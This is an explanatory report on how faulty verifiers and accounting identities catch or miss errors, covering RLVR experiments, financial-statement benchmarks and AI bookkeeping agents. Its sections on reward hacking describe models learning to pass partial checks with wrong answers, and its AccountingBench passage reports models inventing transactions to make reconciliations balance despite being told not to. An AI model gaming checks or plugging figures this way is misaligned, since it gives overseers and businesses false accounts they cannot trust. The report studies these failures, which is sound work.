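*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports an experiment that tracks reward and correctness separately while a model trains on a partial check. The task is to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier checks only the last two of the twelve output digits. Unlike a consistency check, it has the right answer for those digits, but it shares the main weakness of consistency checks, which is that many wrong answers pass.

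To make one wrong answer very easy to produce, the researchers put a hint in each prompt that had the right last pair but mistakes earlier on. A model could pass the verifier by copying it. They first trained the model, the small Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward. Some runs also included audits, which revealed whether a passing answer was correct. The table shows averages over five runs on new problems.

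| | Passes (%) | Correct (%) | Passes but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With audits of all passing answers | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With audits of half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| With audits of a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Judged by the reward alone, training went almost perfectly, but the model nearly stopped solving the problem. A different starting mixture led to the same result, with 98.8% of answers passing the check and 0.5% correct.

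Moya and colleagues explain when this happens. If every correct answer passes, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q), where p is the probability that an answer passes and q is the share of passing answers that are wrong. Training raises p, but the probability of a correct answer still falls if q rises fast enough, specifically when p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

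What happens to q depends on how the model's parameters link the three kinds of answer: correct (G), wrong but passing (H) and rejected (N). For each kind, let s be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Under idealised training in very small steps, the logarithm of the ratio of H to G changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

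The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with q. Passing errors that are already common contribute more to the reward, so training reinforces them more. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour passing errors even more.

The simplest case is a model with only three possible answers, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable weight for each. The expression in brackets then equals 2q − 1, so the wrong answer gains on the right one only if it is already more common. In the two-digit experiment q started at 0.56, but in the running example from the first section it is 0.17, because 141 of 841 passing answers are wrong. In this simple model, training would shrink that share, and accuracy would end up above the 0.83 calculated there. If the errors are spread over many different wrong answers,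 each is rarer and loses ground faster.

Real models do not have a separate weight for each answer, so even a minority of errors can be dangerous. The researchers simulated simple models whose answers share features. When q started at 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. When q started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell from the start.

The experimenters planted the hint and taught the model to copy it. The experiment therefore shows how training affects a shortcut that a model already uses, but it can't show how often models discover shortcuts on their own.

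### What audits add

In the two-digit experiment, no analysis of the training log could have been sure to reveal the problem. If there were a second task in which every answer that passed this verifier was correct, the same model, trained on the same prompts with the same rewards, would produce an identical log. Moya and colleagues prove from this that no program using only the log can distinguish the two tasks. Nor can any adjustment based only on the log guarantee that fewer wrong answers will pass without losing correct ones. A person who reads the answers may well notice something wrong, but only by using outside knowledge of what a right answer looks like.

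Audits supply that knowledge for a sample of answers. The correction in the table adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors that the audits find, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the pass rate rises. Every passing answer is either correct or wrong, so fewer wrong answers that pass, at the same pass rate, means more correct answers.

Auditing a quarter of the passing answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them, and lowered accuracy by only two points. The audit labels mattered more than the refinement of the correction. A cruder correction, which simply pushed against the audited errors, ended with slightly higher accuracy, at 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter. But it learned more slowly, reaching 66% after five rounds, compared with 85% for the refined version. The researchers chose answers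 for audit at random, so any type of error could eventually be audited.

Audits might work less well elsewhere, because this model had already learned to produce correct solutions and only needed to be steered back to them. Gupta and Joshi summarise earlier arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a faulty verifier caused a permanent plateau. Replacing it with a trusted verifier at every tenth step was enough to make the plateau temporary. When the fault was bad enough to make accuracy collapse, Egashira's team had to use the trusted verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded.

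### Measuring a verifier before training

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict the damage. They needed a task where a program could calculate the true quality of every output exactly, and chose access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so for any decision a program can find every minimal set of features that determines it regardless of the other features' values.

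The model had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. Its true score combined precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a minimal set of features that it cited. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on faulty versions of this score while also computing the true score. Before training, they used explanations of known quality to measure each version's "selection error", the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher.

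| What the reward measured | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| The exact score, with similar features merged | 0.03 | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| The exact score, with 15% random misreadings of features | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
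| Only whether the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The model started at 0.73. Where there are two scores, they come from two runs.

A model can always satisfy a reward for citing enough features by citing all of them, and the model learned this shortcut. By the end of one run, the reward was 0.94 on new cases, while the true score had dropped to 0.67. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three decided the case. Rewarding recall alone led to the same padding. As with the motionless spring that conserves energy, a whole class of useless outputs trivially passes the test.

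The reward for the right decision failed differently, because almost every answer soon earned full marks and 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Random misreadings lowered the score but didn't teach the model any trick. Merging similar features did little harm, because the merged version still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. Training compares answers to the same question, so a verifier can score them all too high or too low as long as it ranks them correctly. The same should apply to a physical residual that a coarse grid inflates by a similar amount for every answer.

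Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage grew with the selection error and with the share of training steps that carried any signal. For the same selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations did more than twice as much damage as those that underrated them. The researchers expected a language-model judge to cause trouble because it overrated the model's explanations at the start. But its selection error was only 0.09, and the model trained on it ended at 0.87, as good as a model trained on the exact score.

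The size of the damage is less certain. In ten further runs with different software and models, the reward for citing enough features lowered the true score every time relative to exact training, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. Several planned tests did not explain the difference. Selection error therefore seems more useful for identifying a dangerous reward than for predicting how much harm it will do.

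### What decides the outcome

As in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the result of these experiments depended on whether the model could easily and reliably produce wrong answers that pass. The arithmetic experiments in that survey varied how easily it could do so. Accuracy ended at 85.6% with an exact verifier, but at 0.6% when the verifier also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". A loophole for answers that opened with "Certainly" limited accuracy to 64.3%. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time. Random errors give a model no pattern to exploit, so training can often succeed despite many of them. In one study of mathematics problems, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still scored 72%, against 76% with correct rewards, although a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed.

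Conservation laws are risky rewards by this standard, because many of the wrong answers that satisfy them are simpler than the right one, and in Rushdi's experiments a prompt alone elicited such answers. Training on such a law requires a second signal, which need not be a full solution, to separate these answers from correct ones. For the spring, it was enough to check the starting values and test the equation at every step. But the extinct-population answer started from the right value and had a tiny average residual, so both checks together can still fail when the equation amplifies small errors.

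Both physics systems used ground truth as the second signal. Cai and colleagues compared each output with a reference solution, and Yang and colleagues scored the final answer in every version they trained. Their gains are therefore evidence that physical laws can supplement known answers in training, and can add a good deal in Yang and colleagues' case, but not that a law could replace those answers.

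## Accounting identities as detectors of errors in financial statements

Accounting identities hold because of the way people keep books, unlike energy conservation, which is a fact about nature. In double-entry bookkeeping, bookkeepers record every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. A debit increases an asset or a cost, and a credit increases a liability, equity or revenue. When a company sells goods for $20,000 on credit, it debits receivables (money customers owe) and credits revenue, both by $20,000. If every entry is complete, total debits equal total credits. Bookkeepers test this with a trial balance, which lists the balance of every account and adds up the debit balances and the credit balances separately.

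Three statements summarise a company's accounts. The balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on one date. The income statement subtracts the year's costs from the year's revenue to give net income, or profit. The cash flow statement shows how much cash came in and went out. It usually starts from net income and adjusts for items that did not involve cash.

Suppose a small company starts the year with 40 in cash, 60 in equipment, a loan of 60 and equity of 40, in thousands of dollars. During the year it makes cash sales of 80 and a credit sale of 20, pays costs of 70, buys equipment for 15 and repays 10 of the loan. Ignoring tax and depreciation, its net income is 30, but its operations bring in only 10 in cash because customers still owe 20.

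| Identity | In this company |
|---|---|
| Assets = liabilities + equity | 120 = 50 + 70 |
| The assets add up to their total | 25 cash + 20 receivables + 75 equipment = 120 |
| Revenue − costs = net income | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Net income is the same on the income and cash flow statements | 30 = 30 |
| Cash from operations, investment and financing adds up to the change in cash | 10 − 15 − 10 = −15 |
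| Closing cash is the same on the cash flow statement and balance sheet | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Last year's closing cash is this year's opening cash | 40 = 40 |
| Equity grows by net income minus dividends | 70 − 40 = 30 − 0 |

If a language model copies these statements into a report and gives net income as 33 on the income statement, three identities fail, each by 3. Net income on the income statement is the only figure in all three, so the program can also locate the mistake. If the model instead gives receivables as 22, only the identity for the sum of the assets fails.

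### Fifteen rules and 43 companies

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how many errors such identities catch. Panda took figures from annual reports that 43 large US companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and made altered copies with one wrong number in each, usually off by between 0.5% and 20%. With the 43 originals, this gave 1,985 sets of statements.

A program tested 15 identities with a tolerance of 0.01%. It caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms.

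| Type of error | Number of errors | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures that disagree between statements | 738 | 100 |
| Items or subtotals that do not add up | 516 | 31 |
| Figures that disagree between years | 516 | 14 |
| Any one figure, changed by a set percentage | 172 | 32 |

The perfect score in the first row comes mostly from one rule, which compares net income on two statements. Panda created three types of error between statements, and two of them alter net income on the income statement. These two types account for 516 of the 738 errors, and the rule catches them all. Those 516 errors are about half of everything the program caught. Without the errors in the first row, its catch rate would have been 24%, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of errors in the benchmark.

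The size of an error made almost no difference at this tolerance. Even a small change usually produces a residual well above 0.01% if a rule uses the altered figure. A figure that no rule uses, which has a column of zeros in the matrix notation of the first section, can change by any amount without affecting the residuals. Size begins to matter when the tolerance is wide enough to accept residuals caused by errors. The catch rate fell to 38.6% at a tolerance of 1%, 21.5% at 5% and 3.7% at 20%.

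### When lines are missing

Panda also tried 30 rules instead of 15. These caught every error but also rejected every correct set of statements, so they could not distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones.

The extra rules failed because the data left out many of the lines in the original reports. For example, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory come to $18.2 billion, but its total current assets (those it expects to use or turn into cash within about a year) are $35.0 billion. The extract does not list the items that make up the other $16.8 billion, such as prepaid expenses. One such rule of Panda's equated spending on equipment with all cash used for investment, and was off by more than 1,000% on correct data.

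The same problem arises if the small company's balance sheet omits the line for equipment. Cash and receivables then add up to 45, while total assets are still 120. If a program requires the two to match, it will reject the correct statement, but without that rule it can't detect an error in receivables.

A weaker rule could require only that the visible items not exceed the total. It would accept Cisco's correct figures, but also an overstatement of the three items by up to $16.8 billion, or 92%.

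### Language models as checkers

A person who knows accounting would realise that some lines were missing. To see whether language models would too, Panda gave 14 models a checklist of relationships to test, along with 43 correct sets of statements and 62 that contained an error. The table compares some of these models with the 15 rules on the same statements.

| Checker | Errors caught (%) | Correct statements rejected (%) |
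|---|---|---|
| 15 rules | 51.6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and six others | 100 | 100 |

Nine of the 14 models rejected at least 95% of the correct statements. Newer models were not always better. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted every correct statement, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejected them all.

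The models' arithmetic was usually right. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 found a real gap between the visible figures that missing lines could explain. The problem comes partly from the prompt, whose checklist included checking whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, which is not true of most companies. Panda wrote another version that warns about missing lines but did not compare the models on it, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from the checklist. The checklist is probably not the only cause, since MiniMax M2.5 also rejected every correct statement under two prompts without it.

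A different problem with Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is that the altered figures could be spotted by their decimals. Raising $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. The model sometimes cited these decimals as evidence of an error. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model's catch rate fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms.

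That is well above the rules' 51.6%. The model may have used relationships that the 15 rules leave out, but it may also have memorized the true figures, since these filings are public and probably in its training data. Panda could not rule out memorization.

None of the 43 correct statements triggered a false alarm, but the sample is so small that Panda calculates the true false alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 statements contain an error. A checker with a 79% catch rate would find about 40 of them, but at that false alarm rate it would also reject 78 correct statements, so two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

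### How the benchmark favours the rules

The 15 rules could hardly have raised a false alarm in this experiment, because Panda chose relationships that hold exactly in the unaltered data and discarded companies whose figures were inconsistent. When a company did not report total liabilities, Panda calculated them by subtracting equity from assets, which guarantees that the balance-sheet equation holds.

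The errors are also of a kind that the rules catch easily. As the first section showed, changing a single number always breaks an equation that contains it. Each set of statements has one altered number and the tolerance is tight, so the catch rate mostly measures how many of the altered numbers appear in a rule. Panda acknowledges that real misstatements often involve several coordinated changes, such as inflating revenue and adjusting costs to keep the profit margin plausible.

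In *FinRule-Bench*, Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put several errors into the same statement. They took statements from 2024 annual reports, wrote a program for each accounting rule and altered figures to break particular rules. Language models did well when they had to check one given rule, but much worse when they had to pick the broken rule from a list or find several violations at once. The benchmark also uses these programs as its ground truth, so it doesn't count errors that break none of the rules. It can therefore measure how well a model applies the rules, but not how many accounting errors the rules would miss.

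### Errors that keep the books in balance

Bookkeeping students learn a standard list of the errors that a trial balance misses. *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, part of the accounting syllabus of the British exam board AQA, says that a trial balance can reveal mistakes in addition, swapped digits, unequal debits and credits, and entries with one side missing. It lists six types of error that a trial balance does not reveal: omission, original entry, principle, commission, complete reversal and compensating errors.

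In an error of original entry, the bookkeeper uses the same wrong amount on both sides of the entry. AAT Comment, a publication for accounting technicians, distinguishes an error of principle, which uses the wrong type of account, from an error of commission, which uses the wrong account of the right type. aCOWtancy's *Nature of accounting errors* gives an example of an error of commission, in which a rent payment is recorded as a repair expense. Compensating errors are separate mistakes that happen to cancel.

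The table shows what these errors would do to the small company's accounts. It also includes a duplicated sale and an invented one.

| Error | What the bookkeeper does | Net income | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Records everything correctly | 30 | 120 |
| Omission | Forgets the credit sale of 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Original entry | Records the credit sale as 26 on both sides | 36 | 126 |
| Principle | Treats the new equipment as a running cost | 15 | 105 |
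| Commission | Records rent as repairs | 30 | 120 |
| Complete reversal | Swaps the debit and credit for the credit sale | −10 | 80 |
| Compensating | Adds 5 too much to both revenue and costs | 30 | 120 |
| Duplication | Records the credit sale twice | 50 | 140 |
| Invention | Adds a credit sale of 30 to a customer who does not exist | 60 | 150 |

All eight identities from the start of this section hold in every row. With the invented sale, for example, revenue rises to 130, net income to 60 and receivables to 50. The cash flow statement subtracts from net income the 50 that customers have not paid, which leaves the correct 10 of cash from operations. Equity rises to 100 and the loan is still 50, so the balance sheet balances. A program that tested all the identities with zero tolerance would accept these accounts, which report twice the true profit.

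Closing cash is also correct in every row, so comparing it with the bank statement would not reveal the errors. A rule against negative receivables would flag the reversed sale, which leaves receivables at −20. Asking customers to confirm what they owe could expose the duplicated and invented sales, but this check needs information from outside the statements.

If half of the errors in Panda's benchmark had been of these kinds, the catch rate would have been about 26% instead of 53%. Nobody has measured what share of language models' errors are of these kinds, and it probably depends on the task. A model that copies or summarises finished statements can easily get one number wrong without changing the others, as in the benchmark. When AI agents write the entries themselves, they are more likely to make mistakes that affect both sides, especially if the accounting software rejects entries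 that don't balance.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, gave models some of the missing outside information by supplying a list of transactions with each statement. With this list, the models could in principle detect a missing row, an extra row or an item in the wrong category. The transactions were synthetic because real ones are usually confidential. GPT-4 flagged every statement with a single error as wrong, but it identified the row containing the error only 74% of the time and completed the whole audit, including the corrected statement, only 4% of the time.

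The perfect detection score means little, because the prompt that Wang and colleagues published describes the input as "an incorrect financial statement". GPT-4 also accepted every correct statement, so the researchers presumably used a different prompt for those. The 74% is more informative because the prompt did not reveal which row was wrong. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models would probably do better.

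### Fraud in balanced books

Someone who commits fraud can choose entries that balance. In the early 1990s Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, hid losses in a poorly monitored error account. Banks use such accounts to hold trades with mistakes, such as a wrong account number, until someone corrects them. Leeson went on to make ever larger unauthorised trades, lost more than £800 million and bankrupted the bank. Moving a loss into an error account changes two accounts by the same amount, so total debits still equal total credits. To detect the loss, someone has to examine the error account and ask why the loss is there.

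Fraudulent published accounts can be just as consistent. In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from SEC enforcement cases over companies' accounting. They point out that the figures in such cases may agree with each other even though management has misrepresented where the profit came from. For example, a company might attribute its growth to strong demand when it had really recorded sales too early or delayed recording costs.

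In one task in the benchmark, a model must use the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation to identify what really drove the change in profit. In another, it must judge whether a passage from the company's report is misleading. Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families all struggled with the benchmark. The first task is easier than detecting a fraud in progress, when investors do not yet have the corrected figures.

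### Automated rules on real filings

Companies that report to the SEC attach a machine-readable tag to each figure, in a format called XBRL. A committee of XBRL US, the American organisation for this format, writes automated rules to test these data. It had 148 rules in effect by March 2025, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025). The SEC's filing system uses some of these rules to warn companies about possible errors.

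XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015) sets out 13 identities, starting with the balance-sheet equation. Each rule runs only if the filing contains the figures it needs, which avoids many of the false alarms that Panda's 30 rules raised. The rules also allow for rounding. If one figure is 3 million to the nearest million and another is 3.1 million to the nearest hundred thousand, the rule rounds both to the nearest million and treats them as equal.

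Missing lines are less of a problem for subtotals too, because each filing includes the company's own list of the items that make up each total. A rule in XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022) adds up those items and compares the result with the reported total. It skips earlier years, because a filing may not contain every item for them, and it also skips statements that split figures into categories. Skipping these figures reduces false alarms, but the rule can't catch errors in them.

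The rule's documentation gives an example in which a cash flow statement reported $16.4 million from operations, but the listed items added up to $117.3 million. Subtracting the $50.4 million that the company paid out to make mortgage loans, instead of adding it, removes almost the whole gap. So the reported total was probably right, and the mistake was probably a wrong sign in the machine-readable data.

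A company could avoid the subtotal rule by not listing the components of a total, so XBRL US added a rule, *DQC 0213*, that requires a breakdown of the main totals on the balance sheet. Before approving it in October 2025, the committee removed shareholders' equity from the list of totals and exempted zero values, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Meeting Notes* (2025). At the same meeting, members heard that another rule had been changed because of false positives. According to the committee's March 2025 notes, false positives often emerge only after long testing, and the SEC should wait a year before adopting a new rule.

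Failed sums are a small part of the errors that the rules find. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024) lists the five rules that found the most errors in the first half of 2024. Together they found 10,583 errors, just over 35% of the total. The subtotal rule came fifth with 1,276, or roughly 4% of the total. The top rule, with 3,257 errors, concerns the tags for earnings per share. The second concerns how companies present items in the cash flow statement, and most of its errors in 2024 came from the clients of one service provider. Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, a law firm's list, also begins with choosing the wrong tag.

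A wrong tag is like an error of commission, since the amount is right but the label is wrong. An identity may not detect it, so many of the committee's rules check which tags a company has used and how it has arranged them.

These counts do not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the filings contain. They do not give a false alarm rate either. In 2024 the committee was still planning to count the filings that were checked against each rule and passed. Violations of the rules that the SEC's system uses have fallen, which suggests that companies respond to warnings, but errors that the rules can't detect may not have fallen.

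Published accounts seldom fail the basic identities, because accounting software and auditors remove most imbalances before publication. In XBRL US's *General feedback for US GAAP* (2015), one commenter estimated that 98.9% of public company filings satisfied a set of about 22 identities. The same checks are likely to be more useful on a language model's copy of the accounts, which nobody has checked for imbalances.

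A large company warned in the same consultation that strict rules could make accounts less accurate. Its rounded figures sometimes did not add up, and it could satisfy the proposed rules only by "plugging" them, which means changing a correct figure to make the sum work. This would remove the false alarm but introduce a small error that the rule could not detect.

Accounting identities can also miss errors of scale. XBRL US (2025) reported that a company gave the value of its publicly held shares as $78 million in the readable document and $78 in the tagged data. None of the basic identities uses this figure. The balance-sheet equation would also miss the same mistake if it were made throughout a balance sheet, just as it misses a doubling of every figure. The committee had approved a rule for scaling errors in whole statements by September 2024, and it approved one for the value of public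 shares in October 2025. It opened eight more checks for public comment on 1 December 2026, according to XBRL US's *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance*.

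## AI agents that have to make the books balance

A language model that keeps a company's books writes the journal entries that record each transaction, so it controls some of the figures that a check compares. If the accounts fail a check, the model can correct the mistake, but it can also add an entry that makes the numbers agree without fixing the mistake.

### From invoices to a balance sheet

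*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the whole job, from source documents to balance sheet. Each of its 710 records contains an invented business's opening balances and its paperwork for a month, quarter or year. The paperwork includes invoices, bank statements and contracts, mixed with documents that should not affect the accounts. The model must write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce the closing balance sheet. A program generated the records from accounting rules that people wrote, so it could also calculate the correct answers.

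In 230 of the records, the documents contradict each other. For example, a business charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate that has expired. In these cases, the model should report the contradiction, name its type and leave the entries and balance sheet empty.

For the 480 ordinary records, Tumpati and colleagues calculated two scores. The first checks the balance sheet the model reports. The second checks the balance sheet a program calculates by applying the model's entries to the opening balances. Suppose a model writes correct entries for the small company in the previous section, but forgets the new equipment when it fills in the balance sheet and reports assets of 105 instead of 120. The model fails on the first score but passes on the second, because the program gets 120 from its entries.

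| Model | Reported balance sheet right (%) | Balance sheet calculated from its entries right (%) | Entries written, as a share of the number needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 91 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5 | 54.8 | 94 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7 | 47.3 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 29.2 | 53 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3 | 30.2 | 94 |

Four of the models were much better at writing entries than at adding them up. A program could detect many of their errors without knowing the right answer, by comparing the balance sheet a model reported with the one calculated from its entries. For DeepSeek Chat, the calculated balance sheet was right in 47.3% of the records and the reported one in 6.7%, so in at least 40.6% only the calculated one was right. Since the reported one was wrong in 93.3%, the comparison would catch at least about 44% of the wrong balance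 sheets.

The same check looks less useful for GPT-5. Tumpati and colleagues describe its entries and balance sheets as comparatively consistent with each other, but more than half of the balance sheets were wrong. GPT-5 was the only model run with reasoning on, at a low setting, which may explain why it added more reliably. If so, newer models that reason before they answer would probably have fewer mismatches between their entries and balance sheets, and this check would catch a smaller share of their errors.

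Models also cited the wrong evidence for entries with the right numbers. On a smaller set of 143 records, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents in 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. Balancing rules can't detect this error because they don't use the citations. A stronger instruction to cite carefully lowered the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, so the model's main difficulty seems to be choosing between similar documents.

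Books can balance even when a model takes a figure from the wrong document. In one record, a manufacturer buys materials for £37,480.16, or $49,601.24 at the rate in an exchange-rate notice. By the time the company pays, the pound has risen and the payment costs $51,422.78. The materials should be recorded at $49,601.24, with a currency loss of $1,821.54. A model that overlooked the rate notice could record them at $51,422.78, with no loss. The books would balance and the payment would match the bank statement, but if the materials were still in stock, both assets and profit would be $1,821.54 too high.

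### Showing a model its own mismatch

Tumpati and colleagues then gave three of the models feedback on the smaller set, which has 120 ordinary and 23 contradictory records. A program calculated the balance sheet from the model's entries and listed each section where the model had reported a different figure. In one example, the model reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300, so the program gave both figures and the difference of $2,800. The model could revise its answer once.

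The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for all three models. Accuracy improved as well as consistency, because the score compares each balance sheet with the right answer. The program wrote its feedback without using the right answer, but whenever the entries were right, the calculated figures were also right and the model only had to copy them.

That probably accounts for most of the gain. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 32.5 points, or 39 of the 120 ordinary records. On 45 records, its entries led to the right balance sheet but it reported a wrong one, and the feedback corrected 38 of these. Using the entries to choose the best of three separate answers corrected only 13. By contrast, the feedback in the quantum field theory experiment described earlier listed the failed checks without the numbers, and it helped only one of three models.

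A developer could get much the same improvement by having a program produce the balance sheet. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes a similar accounting system, in which a language model interprets documents and conventional software does the calculations. The entries and balance sheet then always agree, so comparing them no longer reveals anything.

The feedback also made the models worse at identifying contradictions. There were only 23 contradictory records, and the number correctly identified fell by 3 for Gemini 3 Flash (13 percentage points), by 4 for Qwen 3 235B (17 points) and by 12 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (52 points). Gemini's drop is not statistically significant, but after a second round of feedback it grew to 5 records, which is significant.

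Tumpati and colleagues suggest that when a model has not reported a contradiction in its first answer, the feedback steers it towards reconciling the figures rather than questioning the documents. This may well happen, but it can't explain the fall by itself, because those contradictions already counted as missed without feedback. The score can fall only if the models failed on contradictions they had identified correctly without feedback. They may have withdrawn a correct warning after seeing the mismatch, or changed the type of contradiction they named, which also counts as a failure. Some first answers may also have differed between the two runs. The researchers released the models' raw outputs, so someone could count how often each of these happened.

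When a record is contradictory, a model can pass the comparison with a wrong answer. If it accepts the expired certificate and records a sale without tax, its entries and balance sheet can still agree. The experiment shows that feedback from a consistency check can make a model more accurate on one kind of problem and less accurate on another. It does not show that any model recognised a contradiction and hid it to satisfy the check, or how much of the effect came from the figures rather than from having a second turn. Testing a neutral request to revise the answer would help separate those two effects.

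The value of the feedback depends partly on how common contradictory records are. Claude Haiku 4.5 gains at least 30 points on ordinary records and loses 52 on contradictory ones, so the feedback helps overall unless more than a third of the records are contradictory. But this calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and some are harder to catch. A program can detect a balance sheet that disagrees with its own entries, but consistent accounts based on contradictory documents will pass its checks. It might be safer to ask the model about contradictions first, and to require a review before later feedback can overturn a warning.

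### Closing the books month after month

In FinBalance each record covers a single period, so a mistake can't carry over into the next. Penrose, a New York research team, tested models on longer work in AccountingBench, published in July 2025. The benchmark used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models closed the books one month at a time by recording and classifying the month's transactions and confirming the balances. They could query the company's data, write their own software tools and consult eight months of earlier transactions.

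Each month the models had to reconcile the ledger with outside records such as bank statements. The two balances can differ even when both are correct. For example, the ledger may include a week's card sales that the card processor has not yet paid into the bank. Members of the Penrose team said in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on frontpage, that the model had to identify the transactions that made up any difference.

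After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those calculated by human accountants. Later they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars, according to passages of Penrose's report quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Even these figures are somewhat flattering, because Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy.

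The errors built up because each month started from the previous month's balances. The first month's opening balances were clean, but in later months a model might find a bank account's opening balance more than $100,000 away from the bank statement. The team found that models then tended to do nothing, or to make a first pass through the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the next month worse. Penrose cleared each model's working context every month, so having too much text to keep track of was not the only cause of the decline.

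The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Readers in the discussion quote Penrose's explanation that models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. In one log, a model having trouble with sign errors set out to "find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to game the checks, which made the behaviour less frequent at first, but they eventually stopped following the instruction. The discussion gives examples but no rate, so it is unclear how much of the half-million-dollar error came from invented transactions and how much from ordinary mistakes.

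Inventing an entry to close a gap is another form of plugging. Suppose a model records a $3,000 payment from one of the small company's customers that never arrived. The ledger shows cash of $28,000 and receivables of $17,000, while the bank statement shows $25,000. The right correction is to reverse the payment. If the model instead invents a $3,000 office expense, paid in cash, the ledger's cash balance will still match the bank statement.

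| | Cash | Receivables | Total assets | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct accounts | 25 | 20 | 120 | 30 |
| After the false payment | 28 | 17 | 120 | 30 |
| After the plug | 25 | 17 | 117 | 27 |

The plug removes the ledger's one disagreement with the bank, but receivables and profit are both wrong. All eight identities from the previous section hold in every row because the false payment and the invented expense each have equal debits and credits. Someone who compares only the closing balance with the bank statement can no longer detect the error.

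AccountingBench tested models without training them on its checks, but a Penrose team member noted in the discussion that accounting makes it easy to develop intermediate rewards for training. Rewarding a model for passing the reconciliation would also reward plugs. The digit-replacement experiment in an earlier section showed what can happen when a model already produces wrong answers that pass.

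### How far newer models have moved

Newer models still make many mistakes on difficult accounting tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks at ten invented companies, including reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Accountants wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria.

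No model got more than 21.5% of tasks entirely right at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6% entirely right all eight times. Benchek and colleagues chose companies on whose tasks three earlier models had scored low, so these numbers understate how well the models would do on typical bookkeeping.

One of their examples shows how a model can rely too much on figures that agree. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm recorded costs it pays for clients and can later recover. The separate ledger for these costs and the matching account in the main ledger both showed zero. The model also confirmed that three supporting balances agreed, and concluded that the main ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense when they belonged in the account for recoverable costs. The model found the bills but never opened the document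 that authorised the firm to recover them.

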